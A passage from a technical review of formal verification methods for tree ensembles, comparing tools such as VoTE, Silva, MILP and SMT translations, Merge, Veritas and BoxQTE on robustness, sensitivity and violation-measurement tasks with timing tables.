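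Silva's definition of robustness treats a tie as a change of class. In one example, a forest of 100 trees classified an image as a 7, but changes of one brightness step gave classes 2 and 7 equal scores, so Silva reported the image as not robust. A verifier that follows a library's tie-breaking rule might report the same image as robust, so two correct tools with different definitions can give slightly different robustness percentages.

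On an AMD Ryzen 7 1700X processor, Silva checked all 10,000 images of the MNIST test set, with every pixel free to vary, in 20 seconds for a forest of 25 trees of depth 10. With 50 such trees, it took 4,353 seconds, an average of 0.44 seconds per image. The slowest tenth of the images took about 99% of that time, averaging 4.36 seconds each, and the slowest image took 42 seconds.

### Two tools on identical models

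Ranzato and Zanella also compared Silva with VoTE and found Silva faster. On boosted models with 100 trees of depth 10, for example, Silva took 147 seconds and VoTE took 974. However, each tool checked its own models, which were trained with the same settings but were not identical because training is partly random. The forests with 50 trees of depth 5 differed by 3.6 percentage points in robustness, and Ranzato and Zanella could not explain the gap. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) nevertheless repeated that Silva is generally faster.

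In 2021, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani reran the comparison on the models that Ranzato and Zanella had trained. They wrote a converter from Silva's file format to VoTE's and checked it by converting each model back and comparing it with the original. Because Silva's files store leaf values as whole numbers, which Silva rescales during the analysis, they added the same rescaling to VoTE. Both tools ran on one core of an Intel Xeon Gold 6130 processor, with a limit of 60 seconds per image and all pixels free to vary. The table lists the five slowest of the ten models. An unsolved image is one that reached the time limit.

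| Model | Trees | Depth | Time, Silva / VoTE (s) | Memory, Silva / VoTE (MB) | Unsolved, Silva / VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 50 | 5 | 1,680 / 1,234 | 52,745 / 67 | 9 / 6 |
| Forest | 50 | 10 | 6,664 / 4,101 | 51,344 / 127 | 33 / 20 |
| Forest | 75 | 5 | 9,710 / 7,860 | 51,328 / 68 | 91 / 84 |
| Boosted | 100 | 10 | 136 / 83 | 9,591 / 155 | 0 / 0 |
| Boosted | 150 | 10 | 7,745 / 6,795 | 34,589 / 231 | 73 / 68 |

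VoTE was faster on all five, by factors between 1.1 and 1.6. Both tools were limited to one minute per image, which hides part of the difference. On the forest with 75 trees, VoTE spent up to 84 minutes of its 131-minute run on 84 images it left unsolved. Without the limit, the gap might be larger or the order might reverse, because the hardest images would then determine the result.

The difference in memory was much larger. On the forest with 75 trees, VoTE used 68 MB and Silva used 51,328 MB, or 755 times as much. VoTE's memory use hardly changed between 25 and 75 trees because it searches depth-first. Silva's peak memory use was almost the same on all three forests in the table, probably because the time limit stopped its list of postponed boxes from growing further.

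When the tools solved the same number of images, they also found the same number to be robust. This agreement is useful evidence of correctness because separate teams wrote the two programs, and *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models*, a summary of the comparison project, reports that disagreements had exposed bugs in both.

### Running on many cores

Each image can be checked independently, so a test set is easy to divide among processor cores. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani repeated the VoTE runs on 32 cores. The forest with 75 trees of depth 5 took 296 seconds instead of 7,860, a 26.5-fold speedup, and memory use rose only from 68 to 104 MB. The speedup was about 24-fold for the boosted model with 150 trees and 16-fold for the forest with 50 trees of depth 10.

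Silva could not easily do the same. If 32 copies each needed 51 GB at the same time, they would need about 1.6 TB, but the largest computers in the cluster had 384 GiB, enough for only seven copies.

The parallel runs left more images unsolved, 95 instead of 84 on the forest with 75 trees and 36 instead of 20 on the forest with 50 trees of depth 10. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani believe that the cores slowed one another down, so some images that had finished just within the 60-second limit timed out. The percentage of images with a proof therefore depends on the computer and its load as well as on the model. A timeout does not produce a false proof, but anyone who reports this percentage has to state the time limit.

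The limit also helped make the 26.5-fold gain possible. If one image takes 34% of a run, as in the 2019 experiment, sharing the other images among more cores can make the run at most about three times faster. To go further, a program would have to split the box around that image and check the pieces in parallel. A domain rule over one large region needs the same treatment, because it does not already consist of thousands of small checks.

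### Same size, different difficulty

In 2019, VoTE took 23,292 seconds on a boosted digit model with 50 trees of depth 10. It took 5 seconds on a boosted model that Ranzato and Zanella later trained with the same tree count and depth. Their processor was newer, but this cannot explain a difference of more than 4,000-fold. The two models had nearly the same accuracy, 95.7% and 95.3%, but only 16.0% of images were robust in the 2019 model, compared with 92.4% in the later one. If most images are far from any change of class, the first output bounds may be enough to decide them. Tree count and depth alone are therefore not enough to estimate how long a proof will take.

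Ranzato and Zanella added Sensorless, a problem with an intermediate number of inputs. The model must recognise which of 11 conditions an electric drive is in from 48 measurements of its current, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With a margin of 0.01 and forests of depth 10, Silva checked 10,000 test points in 20 seconds with 20 trees, 63 seconds with 25, 213 seconds with 30 and 833 seconds with 35. Each additional five trees multiplied the time by between 3 and 4, and this factor rose slightly, whereas it fell on the collision problem. Increasing the depth again had less and less effect on the time. The 35-tree forests took 48 seconds at depth 5, 833 at depth 10, 1,517 at depth 15 and 1,459 at depth 20.

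On this problem, Silva took longer to verify the boosted models than the forests. With 30 trees of depth 5, it took 1,031 seconds for the boosted model and 20 for the forest. At depth 7, the boosted model took 24,699 seconds, almost seven hours, and classified 99.1% of the test points correctly. A forest with 20 trees of depth 15 took 26 seconds and classified 99.9% correctly. Ranzato and Zanella suggest that a box can reach many more leaves in CatBoost's trees than in a forest's, which would make some points very hard to verify. So the same feature of CatBoost may speed up verification when there are few inputs and slow it down when there are more, but no experiment has varied only the kind of tree.

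### Wider boxes

All of these timings are for small changes around test points, except those for the aircraft advisory rules in the 2021 study. Two later studies from Linköping give some idea of what happens with wider boxes.

*Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023) uses VoTE to check whether models still recognise digits after a rotation of up to 10 degrees and a change in lighting. For each pixel, it finds the lowest and highest brightness over 1,001 rotation angles, then widens the interval to allow for the lighting. For example, if a pixel takes the values 6, 2, 3, 1 and 4 during a rotation and the lighting margin is 1 in each direction, its interval is 0 to 7.

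On a laptop with an Intel Core i7-10875H, verifying 20 boosted trees of depth 5 on 10,000 images took 168 seconds, and verifying a forest of the same size took 1.8 seconds. The forest was robust on only 1.4% of the images and the boosted model on 20.2%, so the forest may have been faster because it failed early. This does not explain the results of a second test, with letters enlarged or shrunk by up to 10%, in which the boosted model was robust on only 0.1% of the images and still took 265 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for the forest. The boosted model also took longer as the boxes widened, with the scaling increasing from 2% to 10%.

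The conclusion that the models performed "spectacularly poorly" needs some caution. Each interval treats its pixel as independent of the others, so the box also contains images that combine pixels from different rotations, which no real rotation could produce. A model that passes the check is stable on all the angles tested, but if a model fails, the counterexample may not be a rotated digit.

The regions are wider still in *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023). An explanation here is a set of input values that guarantees the model's decision whatever the other inputs are. In the paper's example, a model refuses a loan to an applicant with low income, low education, no criminal record and some missed payments. The low education and missed payments alone guarantee the refusal, so the explanation can leave out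 the other two facts. To check an explanation, a program fixes the chosen inputs, lets all others take any value, and tests whether the decision can change.

Törnblom and colleagues wrote a sound and complete checker for this question, using abstract interpretation. In a case study from earlier work, it was 2,500 times faster overall than the best existing alternative. The speed matters because the search for a good explanation calls the checker repeatedly, and some predictions had more than 500,000 explanations from which no input could be removed. Such a check is closer to a domain rule than a small margin is, because a rule such as "brake if the obstacle is close" also restricts a few inputs and leaves the others free.

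## Verifiers built on solvers, graphs and search

VoTE and Silva cut the input space along one tree after another until they can decide every piece. Other verifiers translate the ensemble into a problem for a general-purpose solver, turn its leaves into a graph, or search directly for the highest or lowest output. Most of them look for the exact margin of a decision, which is the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class, instead of checking robustness for one chosen ε. If the exact margin takes too long to find, a lower limit on it still guarantees that no change smaller than that limit can alter the decision.

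### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) optimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues formulated the search for the exact margin as a MILP problem, and their method is still a speed baseline in later studies.

The translation has a 0-or-1 variable for each different threshold and another variable for each leaf. In the braking model, let p2 be 1 if r ≤ 2 and 0 otherwise, and define p5 in the same way for r ≤ 5, q40 for s ≤ 40 and q60 for s ≤ 60. Let a1, a2 and a3 stand for the leaves +3, −2 and +1 of tree 1, and b1, b2 and b3 for the leaves −2, +2 and −1 of tree 2. A leaf variable is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. The constraints are:

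1. p2 ≤ p5 and q40 ≤ q60, because a distance of at most 2 is also at most 5, and likewise for speed.
2. a1 + a2 + a3 = 1 and b1 + b2 + b3 = 1, because an input reaches one leaf per tree.
3. a1 = p2 and b1 = q40, which tie the test at the top of each tree to the leaves below it.
4. a2 ≤ q60 ≤ 1 − a3 and b2 ≤ p5 ≤ 1 − b3, which do the same for the lower tests.
5. 3a1 − 2a2 + a3 − 2b1 + 2b2 − b3 ≤ 0, which means that the model does not brake.

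At r = 3 and s = 70 the model brakes with a score of 3. To find the exact margin of this decision, the solver minimises z, which must be at least as large as the change in r and the change in s. The change in r is 2 − 2p5 + p2, which is 0 if r stays between 2 and 5, 1 if r falls to 2, and 2 if r rises past 5. The change in s is 10q60 + 20q40.

In branch and bound, a solver usually begins by letting the 0-or-1 variables take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that it can solve quickly. Here the result is z = 1.67, with p5 and q60 both equal to 1/6. No input can produce these fractional values, but the relaxed problem also includes every valid solution, so the exact margin cannot be below 1.67. The solver then splits on p5. With p5 = 1, z is at least 10. With p5 = 0, z is 2 and every variable is a whole number. The exact margin is therefore 2, which agrees with the earlier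 result that the decision is robust for ε = 2 but not for ε = 3.

The number of variables and constraints grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but the problem is hard because the solver may have to split many times. Kantchelian and colleagues reduce the number of splits by declaring only the threshold variables as integers, since the constraints then force the leaf variables to be 0 or 1.

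An engineer can add constraints that rule out impossible inputs. If three inputs record which of three gears a car is in, exactly one of them must be 1, and a single equation on the threshold variables enforces this.

The counterexample in the braking model requires r to be slightly above 5. A linear program cannot express a strict inequality, so the implementation adds a guard of 0.0001, about the size of the solver's numerical tolerance. This guard is harmless for a margin of 2, but it matters more for one spam-detection model in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, whose average exact margin is 0.00076 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1.

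Kantchelian and colleagues ran the commercial solver Gurobi on 100 images of the digits 2 and 6. Their boosted model had 1,000 trees of depth 4, and their forest had 80 trees with depths up to 22. Both misclassified at most 0.25% of the test set, yet they were the easiest to fool of all the models compared, which included linear classifiers and a neural network. The researchers then trained a boosted model on more than 11 million images designed to fool it. This training made the model harder to fool by changing a few pixels, but easier to fool by small changes spread over many. Verification also became much harder, and Gurobi was still searching after a day on a six-core processor.

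### Logical formulas

An SMT solver can answer the yes-or-no version of the question. Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, presented VeriGB, which writes each tree as a list of alternatives, one per leaf. Tree 1 of the braking model becomes

(r ≤ 2 and w1 = 3) or (r > 2 and s ≤ 60 and w1 = −2) or (r > 2 and s > 60 and w1 = 1).

Exactly one alternative holds for any input, so w1 always equals the tree's output. The full formula joins the lists for all trees with "and" and sets the model's output to the sum of the w values. It also adds the permitted changes and the negation of the requirement. For the decision at r = 3, s = 70 with ε = 3, these constraints are |r − 3| ≤ 3, |s − 70| ≤ 3 and w1 + w2 ≤ 0. Any input that makes the whole formula true is a counterexample, such as r = 5.5, s = 70. If no input does, the decision is robust.

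Before calling the solver, VeriGB removes every alternative that contradicts the limits on r and s, which cannot change the answer. In the example, s cannot fall below 67, so the leaves that require s ≤ 60 or s ≤ 40 are removed and two alternatives per tree remain. VeriGB also splits the question by class, so that separate processor cores can check whether each class could replace the original one.

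The published formula for the predicted class contains a slip. It requires that, for at least one class j, the predicted class is j exactly when j has the highest score, but this condition has to hold for every class. Suppose there are three classes, class 1 has the highest score, and the predicted class is set to 2. The condition still holds for class 3, which is neither the highest-scoring class nor the predicted one, so the solver may accept the wrong answer. A program that followed the printed version would be useless because it would report a counterexample for every input, but it would not produce a false proof.

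Einziger and colleagues showed that changing pixels by at most 3 brightness levels out of 256 made a boosted model for traffic signs classify an 80 km/h speed limit sign as a 30 km/h one.

SMT solvers for linear arithmetic usually calculate with exact fractions, so they need no guard value. But the deployed model adds rounded numbers, and when the exact sum is very close to zero, the model's sum can have the opposite sign. An engineer can allow for this by proving a stricter rule, for example that the score is at least 0.001 rather than merely above 0.

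### Graphs of overlapping leaves

The graph method relies on the fact that if every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a common point. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* makes each leaf within reach of the test point a node and connects two nodes if their boxes overlap. A feasible path combination is then a clique, a set of nodes in which every two are connected, with one node from each of the B trees. The decision is robust if no such clique has leaf values whose sum changes the class.

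Listing all of these cliques would be the same as listing the classes, so the algorithm stops partway. Devos and colleagues call it Merge. It works in levels:

1. Put the trees into small groups, usually pairs.
2. In each group, find every feasible combination of leaves. Replace each with one new node that has the intersection of the boxes and the sum of the values.
3. Add up the largest values of all the groups. This gives an upper bound on the sum of the whole ensemble.
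4. If the bound does not settle the question, treat each group as a single tree and repeat.

Before any merging, the bound in step 3 is the ordinary output bound. It tightens as the groups grow, because the algorithm excludes contradictory leaves within a group, and it is exact once a single group remains. If groups are merged in pairs, 200 trees reach a single group after eight levels.

The grouping affects how soon the bound improves. Suppose tree A outputs 1 if r ≤ 2 and 0 otherwise, and tree B does the opposite. An ensemble with two copies of each always outputs 2, but its ordinary upper bound is 4. If each A is paired with a B, every new node has the value 1, and the bound falls to 2 at the first level. If A is paired with A and B with B, the new nodes have the values 2 and 0, so the bound stays at 4 until the second level.

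Merge checks one ε at a time and returns yes or no. To find a margin, it repeats the check ten times, each time halving the range that can contain the largest provable ε. The table gives average times per test point on ordinary boosted models and the margin Merge proved as a share of the exact margin from MILP.

| Task | Inputs | Trees | MILP (s) | Merge (s) | Share of exact margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
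| Breast cancer | 10 | 4 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| Forest cover type | 54 | 80 | 355 | 3.39 | 0.79 |
| Web spam | 254 | 100 | 47.2 | 0.404 | 0.66 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 28 | 300 | about 4,080 | 1.29 | 0.79 |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 200 | 367 | 5.14 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 200 | 1,150 | 11.8 | 0.86 |

On HIGGS, MILP took 68 minutes per point and Merge took 1.29 seconds, about 3,000 times less. The MILP averages for forest cover, HIGGS and the two image tasks are based on 50 points instead of 500, so the ratios for those datasets are less certain.

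Relaxing the MILP without splitting also gives a guaranteed margin, but a loose one. On HIGGS, solving the relaxed program still took 50 minutes per point and gave a margin of 0.00035, an eighth of the exact 0.0028.

The same experiments included models trained to resist small changes. On the digits, this training raised the average exact margin from 0.011 to 0.264. On the robust model, MILP took 615 seconds per image, while Merge took 12.6 seconds and reached 96% of the exact margin. At a margin of 0.2, Merge proved that 78% of the test images were both correct and robust.

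Adding a level can sharply increase the time and memory Merge needs. On ten points from the forest cover data, Devos and colleagues measured an average of 0.43 seconds for two levels and 11 seconds for three. With four levels, Merge ran out of its 8 GiB of memory without producing a result. A user with five seconds per point therefore gets the two-level answer and cannot use the remaining time to improve it.

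### Best-first search

Veritas, built by Devos and colleagues, takes much smaller steps, adding one leaf at a time to a partial path combination. It searches for the highest output over a region, or the lowest if the leaf values are negated. For each partial combination, it adds the values of the chosen leaves to the highest value that each remaining tree could still contribute within the current box. It then extends the combination with the highest total, following A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm.

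The rule that the braking model must score above 0 whenever r ≤ 4 and s > 50 shows the order of the search. Veritas would look for the lowest score in this region. Choosing a leaf of tree 1 gives three partial combinations:

- r ≤ 2 contributes 3, and tree 2 can add only 2, for a total of 5.
- 2 < r ≤ 4 with s ≤ 60 contributes −2, for a total of 0.
- 2 < r ≤ 4 with s > 60 contributes 1, for a total of 3.

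The search continues with the total of 0 and adds tree 2's leaf +2, which completes a combination with a score of 0. No other combination can score below 3, so 0 is the exact minimum, and r = 3, s = 55 is a counterexample. VoTE, which searches depth-first, would have explored r ≤ 2 first.

The totals are optimistic, so they may be better than what the remaining trees can contribute together, but never worse. The best total on the waiting list is therefore always a sound bound on the answer, and this bound tightens as the search proceeds.

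To find complete combinations sooner, Veritas can multiply the estimate for the remaining trees by a weight w between 0 and 1, which favours combinations that are already nearly complete. Each one it completes gives a concrete input, and the model's output there is a lower limit on the highest possible output. Devos and colleagues also state that the highest possible output is at most the output found divided by w. This is true if no leaf value is negative, but boosted trees usually have negative leaves. For example, if the search finds an output of −4 with w = 0.5, the formula gives an upper limit of −8, which is below the output already found. A safety argument should take its upper limit from the unweighted search, which Devos and colleagues also recommend because it tends to converge faster.

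The comparison used boosted models trained with the same tree counts and depths as those in the Merge study. The percentages are again the proven margin as a share of the exact margin.

| Task | MILP (s) | Merge (s) | Merge's margin | Veritas (s) | Veritas's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type | 37.3 | 2.88 | 56.9% | 0.505 | 99.2% |
| HIGGS | 2,640 | 2.87 | 46.3% | 1.45 | 88.1% |
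| Web spam | 36.2 | 1.17 | 68.5% | 1.34 | 94.7% |
| MNIST digits | 30.2 | 4.26 | 83.5% | 2.21 | 85.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 | 0.253 | 86.8% | 6.47 | 90.8% |
| Digits 2 and 6 only | 0.66 | 0.0707 | 91.7% | 1.6 | 95.1% |

Veritas proved larger margins than Merge on every task, though it was not always faster, and it never used more than 150 MiB of memory. MILP did better here than in 2019, partly because of a newer version of Gurobi. On the 1,000-tree model for the digits 2 and 6, MILP found exact margins in less time than Veritas needed for approximate ones, and Devos and colleagues could not explain why. An engineer should therefore try an exact solver before settling for a bound.

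These tests cover small regions around known points, but a domain rule usually covers a much wider region, where more leaves are reachable. An earlier version of the paper by Devos and colleagues tested such regions with 2,160 random problems on each of four datasets, using models of 25 to 500 trees and regions that left between 10% and nearly all of the leaves reachable. Each problem had a 30-second time limit. Veritas found the exact optimum three to five times as often as Merge. On three of the datasets, its upper and lower bounds were within 50% of each other in more than 95% of cases, compared with 3 to 11% for Merge. On HIGGS, Veritas's bounds were that close in only 69% of cases.

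A gap of 50% can be enough for a rule with room to spare, but not for one that the model only just meets.

Veritas can also use constraints to answer domain-specific questions. Devos and colleagues used it to find where a player outside the penalty area should shoot from, according to a model of soccer shots with 100 trees of depth 4. Some of the best positions it found were next to the corner flag, which makes no sense. The training data contained only 11 shots from within 5 metres of the corner, and 8 of them were goals, probably because the people labelling the data recorded a ball from the corner as a shot only when it went in or forced a save. A test set labelled in the same way would not have exposed this fault.

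The comparison treats each problem with more than two classes as a set of two-class problems. In their 2024 paper, Devos, Cascioli and Davis warn against doing this naively and propose an approximate search over all classes at once.

### How training affects solver time

The Merge and Veritas studies timed only boosted models. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared eight training methods on six datasets, most of them tabular. They solved Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP with SCIP, an open-source solver, on one processor core. For each dataset, they chose a margin at which about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct predictions could be changed.

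Checking a test set of at most about 2,000 points took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds. On each dataset, the slowest kind of model took about 100 times as long as the fastest. Boosted models were roughly ten times as fast to verify as forests, whereas in Silva's results on the electric drive data they took much longer. The two studies used different verifiers, tasks and training libraries, so neither result is a safe guide for a new project.

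Part of the difference may come from model size, because Gerlach and colleagues tuned the depth and number of trees separately for each method. Robustness may also play a part, because a solver can stop at the first counterexample, so a model that nearly always fails can be quick to check. Ordinary boosted models were among the fastest to verify but also among the least robust. On a fraud detection dataset, one classified 76% of the points correctly but only 3% both correctly and robustly.

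Gerlach and colleagues judged two kinds of robust forest the most efficient to train, but both took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. A developer who tries many settings and verifies each candidate would therefore spend most of the time on verification.

### Rules about two or three inputs

Local robustness is checked around a known input, but some requirements have no such starting point, and the verifier has to find two or more related inputs itself.

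One of these is sensitivity, meaning whether changing only selected inputs, such as race, can alter the decision. As in the monotonicity check, a solver can search for a pair of cases that get different decisions, using two copies of the model that share all other inputs. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* also uses the model's confidence to ignore pairs in which both outputs are close to the decision threshold. Its tool, SensPB, uses a pseudo-Boolean solver, which handles linear inequalities over 0/1 variables. These solvers normally require whole-number coefficients, so the leaf values need scaling and rounding. If each leaf value is off by at most 0.0005, the sum of 800 trees can be off by up to 0.4, and a proof has to allow for that error.

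*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (2026) proves that deciding sensitivity is NP-hard even for trees of depth 1. Local robustness under L∞ is easy for sums of such trees, but sensitivity is harder because the shared inputs can take any value. Suppose a model approves a loan when its sum is positive, and race contributes −1 or +1. Race can change the decision only if the other trees add up to more than −1 and at most 1. If three other trees contribute ±30, ±50 and ±80, they can add up to 80 − 50 − 30 = 0, so the model is sensitive. With ±30, ±50 and ±90, the sum is always at least 10 away from 0, so the model is not sensitive. Deciding whether signs can be chosen so that a list of numbers adds up to 0 is the partition problem, which is NP-complete.

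The 2026 paper nevertheless reports results for ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8, using an improved MILP translation, and extends the method to models with more than two classes. It also searches for pairs close to the training data, which a reviewer is more likely to take seriously than pairs that describe impossible applicants. But finding no pair near the data does not rule out pairs involving unusual applicants elsewhere in the input space.

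Chandra and colleagues need three copies of the model to find glitches, one for each point of the jump and its reversal. The strength of a glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer points. For the student grades 8.6, 8.65 and 8.7, with 0 for rejection and 1 for acceptance, the strength is 1/0.1 = 10. A glitch requires at least two thresholds for the same input variable between the outer points, one on each side of the middle point.

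In one model that estimates whether a breast tumour is malignant, the predicted probability of cancer goes from 0.80 to 0.29 and back up to 0.71 as a measure of dents in the cell outlines rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 to 0.0539. Three oncologists confirmed that this is an anomaly. But the listed input also contains a standard error of −0.6, which is impossible. A tree's output depends only on which side of each threshold a value lies, so a possible value may well give the same outputs. Simple limits on each input would have shown whether the anomaly also occurs with possible values.

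Robustness failures are often less informative than glitches. Chandra and colleagues found 392 failures around test points for one diabetes model, but only 23 glitches. For 389 of the failures, the nearby training data contained both classes, so some change of decision was to be expected.

Their experiments also compare MILP and SMT. For each input of a model, they used the MILP solver Gurobi and the SMT solver Z3 to check whether a glitch of at least a given strength exists, with a limit of 5,000 seconds.

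| Model | Trees | Gurobi, average (s) | Gurobi, unsolved | Z3, average (s) | Z3, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.78 | 0 of 8 | 1,149 | 0 of 8 |
| Engine misfires (ijcnn1) | 60 | 4.5 | 0 of 22 | – | 22 of 22 |
| Web spam | 100 | 393 | 0 of 99 | – | 99 of 99 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 216 | 2 of 357 | – | 357 of 357 |

The MILP translation had a clear advantage for rules that cover the whole input space, but this does not show that SMT is slow for local robustness, where removing unreachable leaves makes the formula much smaller. Finding the strongest glitch anywhere in a model was even harder than checking those rules, and Gurobi reached the time limit on 5 of 15 models, including one with only 60 trees.

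### What a stopped run still gives

Hard models will exceed any time limit, so what a verifier returns at timeout matters. VoTE and Silva leave the input point unsolved. The other methods differ as follows.

| Method | If it finishes | If it stops early |
|---|---|---|
| MILP | Exact margin and the nearest counterexample | Best counterexample so far and a lower limit that is usually very loose |
| SMT | A counterexample or a proof that none exists | No answer |
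| Merge | Exact margin | Guaranteed margin from the last completed level, without a counterexample |
| Veritas | Exact optimum and an input that reaches it | Upper and lower limits, usually with a concrete input |

MILP solvers produce upper and lower bounds throughout a run, but these tend to stay far apart almost until the end. In experiments by Devos and colleagues, the MILP runs took 114 hours in total, and stopping each one once its bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes. Veritas took 2.7 hours for the same points and came within 20% of the exact margin in 82% of cases.

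Bounds from an unfinished run can settle a requirement even when the optimum is unknown. Suppose the braking score must be above 0 throughout some region. If Veritas stops after bounding the lowest score between 0.4 and 0.9, the requirement holds. If the bounds are −0.6 and −0.1, the requirement fails, and the input that gave −0.1 is a counterexample. Only a range that includes 0, such as −0.2 to 0.5, leaves the question open, and a longer run might settle it.

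A safety argument can rely only on a lower limit on the margin, which Merge and Veritas provide for every point on which they complete at least one step. The best counterexample from an unfinished MILP run gives only an upper limit, and the exact margin may be much smaller. Kantchelian and colleagues had to use such upper limits for their specially trained model, taking the best solution after an hour, which can make the model look more robust than it is.

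## Measuring how much of the input space breaks a requirement

A verifier that finds a violation usually stops and returns one counterexample. An engineer deciding what to do with the model also needs to know how much of the input space is affected, which may be a small region or half of it. The equivalence classes of a tree ensemble cover the input space without overlapping, so a program can find the classes that violate the requirement and add up their sizes.

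The braking model's score must be above 0 whenever r ≤ 4 and s > 50. The model breaks this rule only where 2 < r ≤ 4 and 50 < s ≤ 60. The rule applies to an area of 4 × 50 = 200, and the failing box has an area of 2 × 10 = 20. The model breaks the rule on 10% of the region where it applies, or 2% of the whole input space. Larger models have too many classes to list, so they need methods that group the classes, bound the total or estimate it.

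### Violation ranges and input filters

Sato, Kuruma and colleagues at Hitachi wanted to keep a faulty model in use by filtering its inputs (*Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges*, 2019). The filter detects inputs on which the model may break the requirement, and either rejects them or passes them to separate software. The researchers doubted that retraining could remove every fault, because it affects the whole model and may introduce new ones.

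Their method finds the ranges to filter in three steps:

1. An SMT solver looks for a counterexample, which becomes the starting point of a range.
2. The program takes each input in turn and searches a thin slab on either side of the range. If the solver finds a violation in a slab, the range grows to include it.
3. When the range can grow no further, the program looks for a counterexample outside it and starts again. It stops when the solver proves that none is left.

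Every violating input then lies in some range, but the ranges also contain valid inputs. Suppose the braking score had to be above 0 whenever s > 40. Classes 4, 5 and 7 break this rule and together form an L shape. A range that starts at r = 3, s = 50 grows into the box around the L, with r from 2 to 10 and s from 40 to 100. A quarter of this box is class 6, where the model satisfies the rule.

To narrow a range, the program cuts it along the edges of slabs that contained no violation and drops any outer piece that the solver proves free of violations. Cutting at r = 5 and then at s = 60 isolates class 6, which the program drops. If it cuts at s = 60 first, classes 6 and 7 stay together in a piece that contains violations, and the program doesn't cut outer pieces again. It therefore tries the cuts in ten random orders and keeps the result with the smallest volume.

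The case study used 100 XGBoost trees of depth 3 that predict house prices from seven inputs. The solver proved in about a second that the predicted price stays below 10 million. The requirement that the price be above 50,000 failed, and the program found two violation ranges in 710 seconds. The third requirement, that a house with a living room of 7,000 or more cost at least 500,000, also failed. The program needed 1,064 seconds and 822 solver calls to extract one violation range and reduce it to 74% of its original volume. That range begins at a living room size of 6,977, so the filter would also stop some houses to which the requirement does not apply.

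Sato and colleagues did not measure how much of each range violates the requirement, so the volume of the ranges is only an upper limit on the violating volume.

The method becomes slow as models grow. The search for violations of the minimum price finished within the 24-hour limit with 180 trees but not with 190. Proving the maximum price took a single solver call, but with 320 trees that call lasted 20 hours. Sato and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 trees with a depth below 5. Coarser settings cut the time on the 180-tree model from 84,575 to 27,538 seconds, but the ranges had almost three times the volume.

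A simpler safeguard is to run the model and compare its output with the requirement, which blocks exactly the violating inputs. Sato and colleagues prefer the filter because it acts before the model runs. But tree ensembles are quick to evaluate, so the output check looks like the better choice in most systems for a rule about one input at a time. Developers can still use the ranges for diagnosis, to see where to collect more training data.

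### Upper and lower limits at any time

For fairness and robustness rules that compare two inputs, Zhao and colleagues built BoxQTE, which calculates the share of the input space that violates the rule. For each pair of boxes in which their SMT formula finds a counterexample, BoxQTE finds the part of the first box that lies within the allowed distance of the second. These parts can overlap when the same first box appears in several pairs, so BoxQTE takes the volume of their union, then adds up the volumes for all boxes.

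A full search may take too long, so BoxQTE keeps running totals. Suppose the input space has a volume of 1,000 and the rule covers only inputs on which the model is confident enough. So far, BoxQTE has found boxes with a total volume of 200 where confidence is too low. It has also fully examined confident boxes with a total volume of 500 and found that the model breaks the rule in 40 of those 500 units, which leaves a volume of 300 unexamined.

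- If none of the remainder violates the rule, the violating share is at least 40/800 = 5%.
- If all of it does, the share is (40 + 300)/800 = 42.5%.

The true share lies between these limits. If some of the remainder also has low confidence, the rule covers a smaller volume, but the share stays within the limits. For example, the share is 40/500 = 8% if all 300 are excluded. BoxQTE examines the largest boxes first to narrow the gap quickly. In one run, this order brought the limits within 0.014 of each other after 250 seconds, compared with 0.605 without it.

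Zhao and colleagues trained XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 3 on five datasets. The table shows the share of possible inputs for which changing only the sensitive input can change the decision. The last column gives the time for a harder version, in which the other numerical inputs may also shift by up to 10% of their range.

| Dataset | Inputs | Sensitive input | Violating share | Time (s) | Time with 10% shifts (s) |
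|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 13 | Gender | 0 | under 0.1 | 90 |
| Bank (marketing) | 16 | Age | 8.2% | 102 | 188 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6 | Gender | 1.5% | 34 | 43 |
| German Credit | 20 | Gender | 2.2% | 31 | 114 |
| LSAC (law students) | 11 | Gender | 0 | under 0.1 | 543 |

The two zeros are proofs that gender alone never changes the decision, perhaps because those trees do not test it.

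No earlier tool measured such shares for tree ensembles, so Zhao and colleagues wrote a baseline, CegarQuant, using ideas from tools for neural networks. It uses the solver to check whether a region contains a counterexample. If not, it marks the region as fair. Otherwise, it splits the region in two and checks each half. The comparison covered 25 combinations of dataset and rule, with a limit of ten minutes for each. BoxQTE found the exact share in all 25, taking 131 seconds on average. Three versions of the baseline, which differed in how they split regions, finished 5, 9 and 6 cases. None of them finished any of the 15 cases that allowed 10% shifts. Without shifts, the version that splits at the trees' own thresholds was sometimes faster than BoxQTE. On COMPAS with gender, for example, it took 5 seconds instead of 34.

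The baseline is at a disadvantage because it never recognises when a whole region violates the rule, so it keeps splitting such regions. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), which measures violating shares for neural networks, describes an exact method that also stops at wholly unsafe regions. One more solver call can detect such a region if the rule is about single inputs, but for a rule about pairs the solver would have to show that every input in the region has a violating partner, which is harder. The comparison therefore favours BoxQTE for pair rules but does not show how BoxQTE would perform on rules about single inputs.

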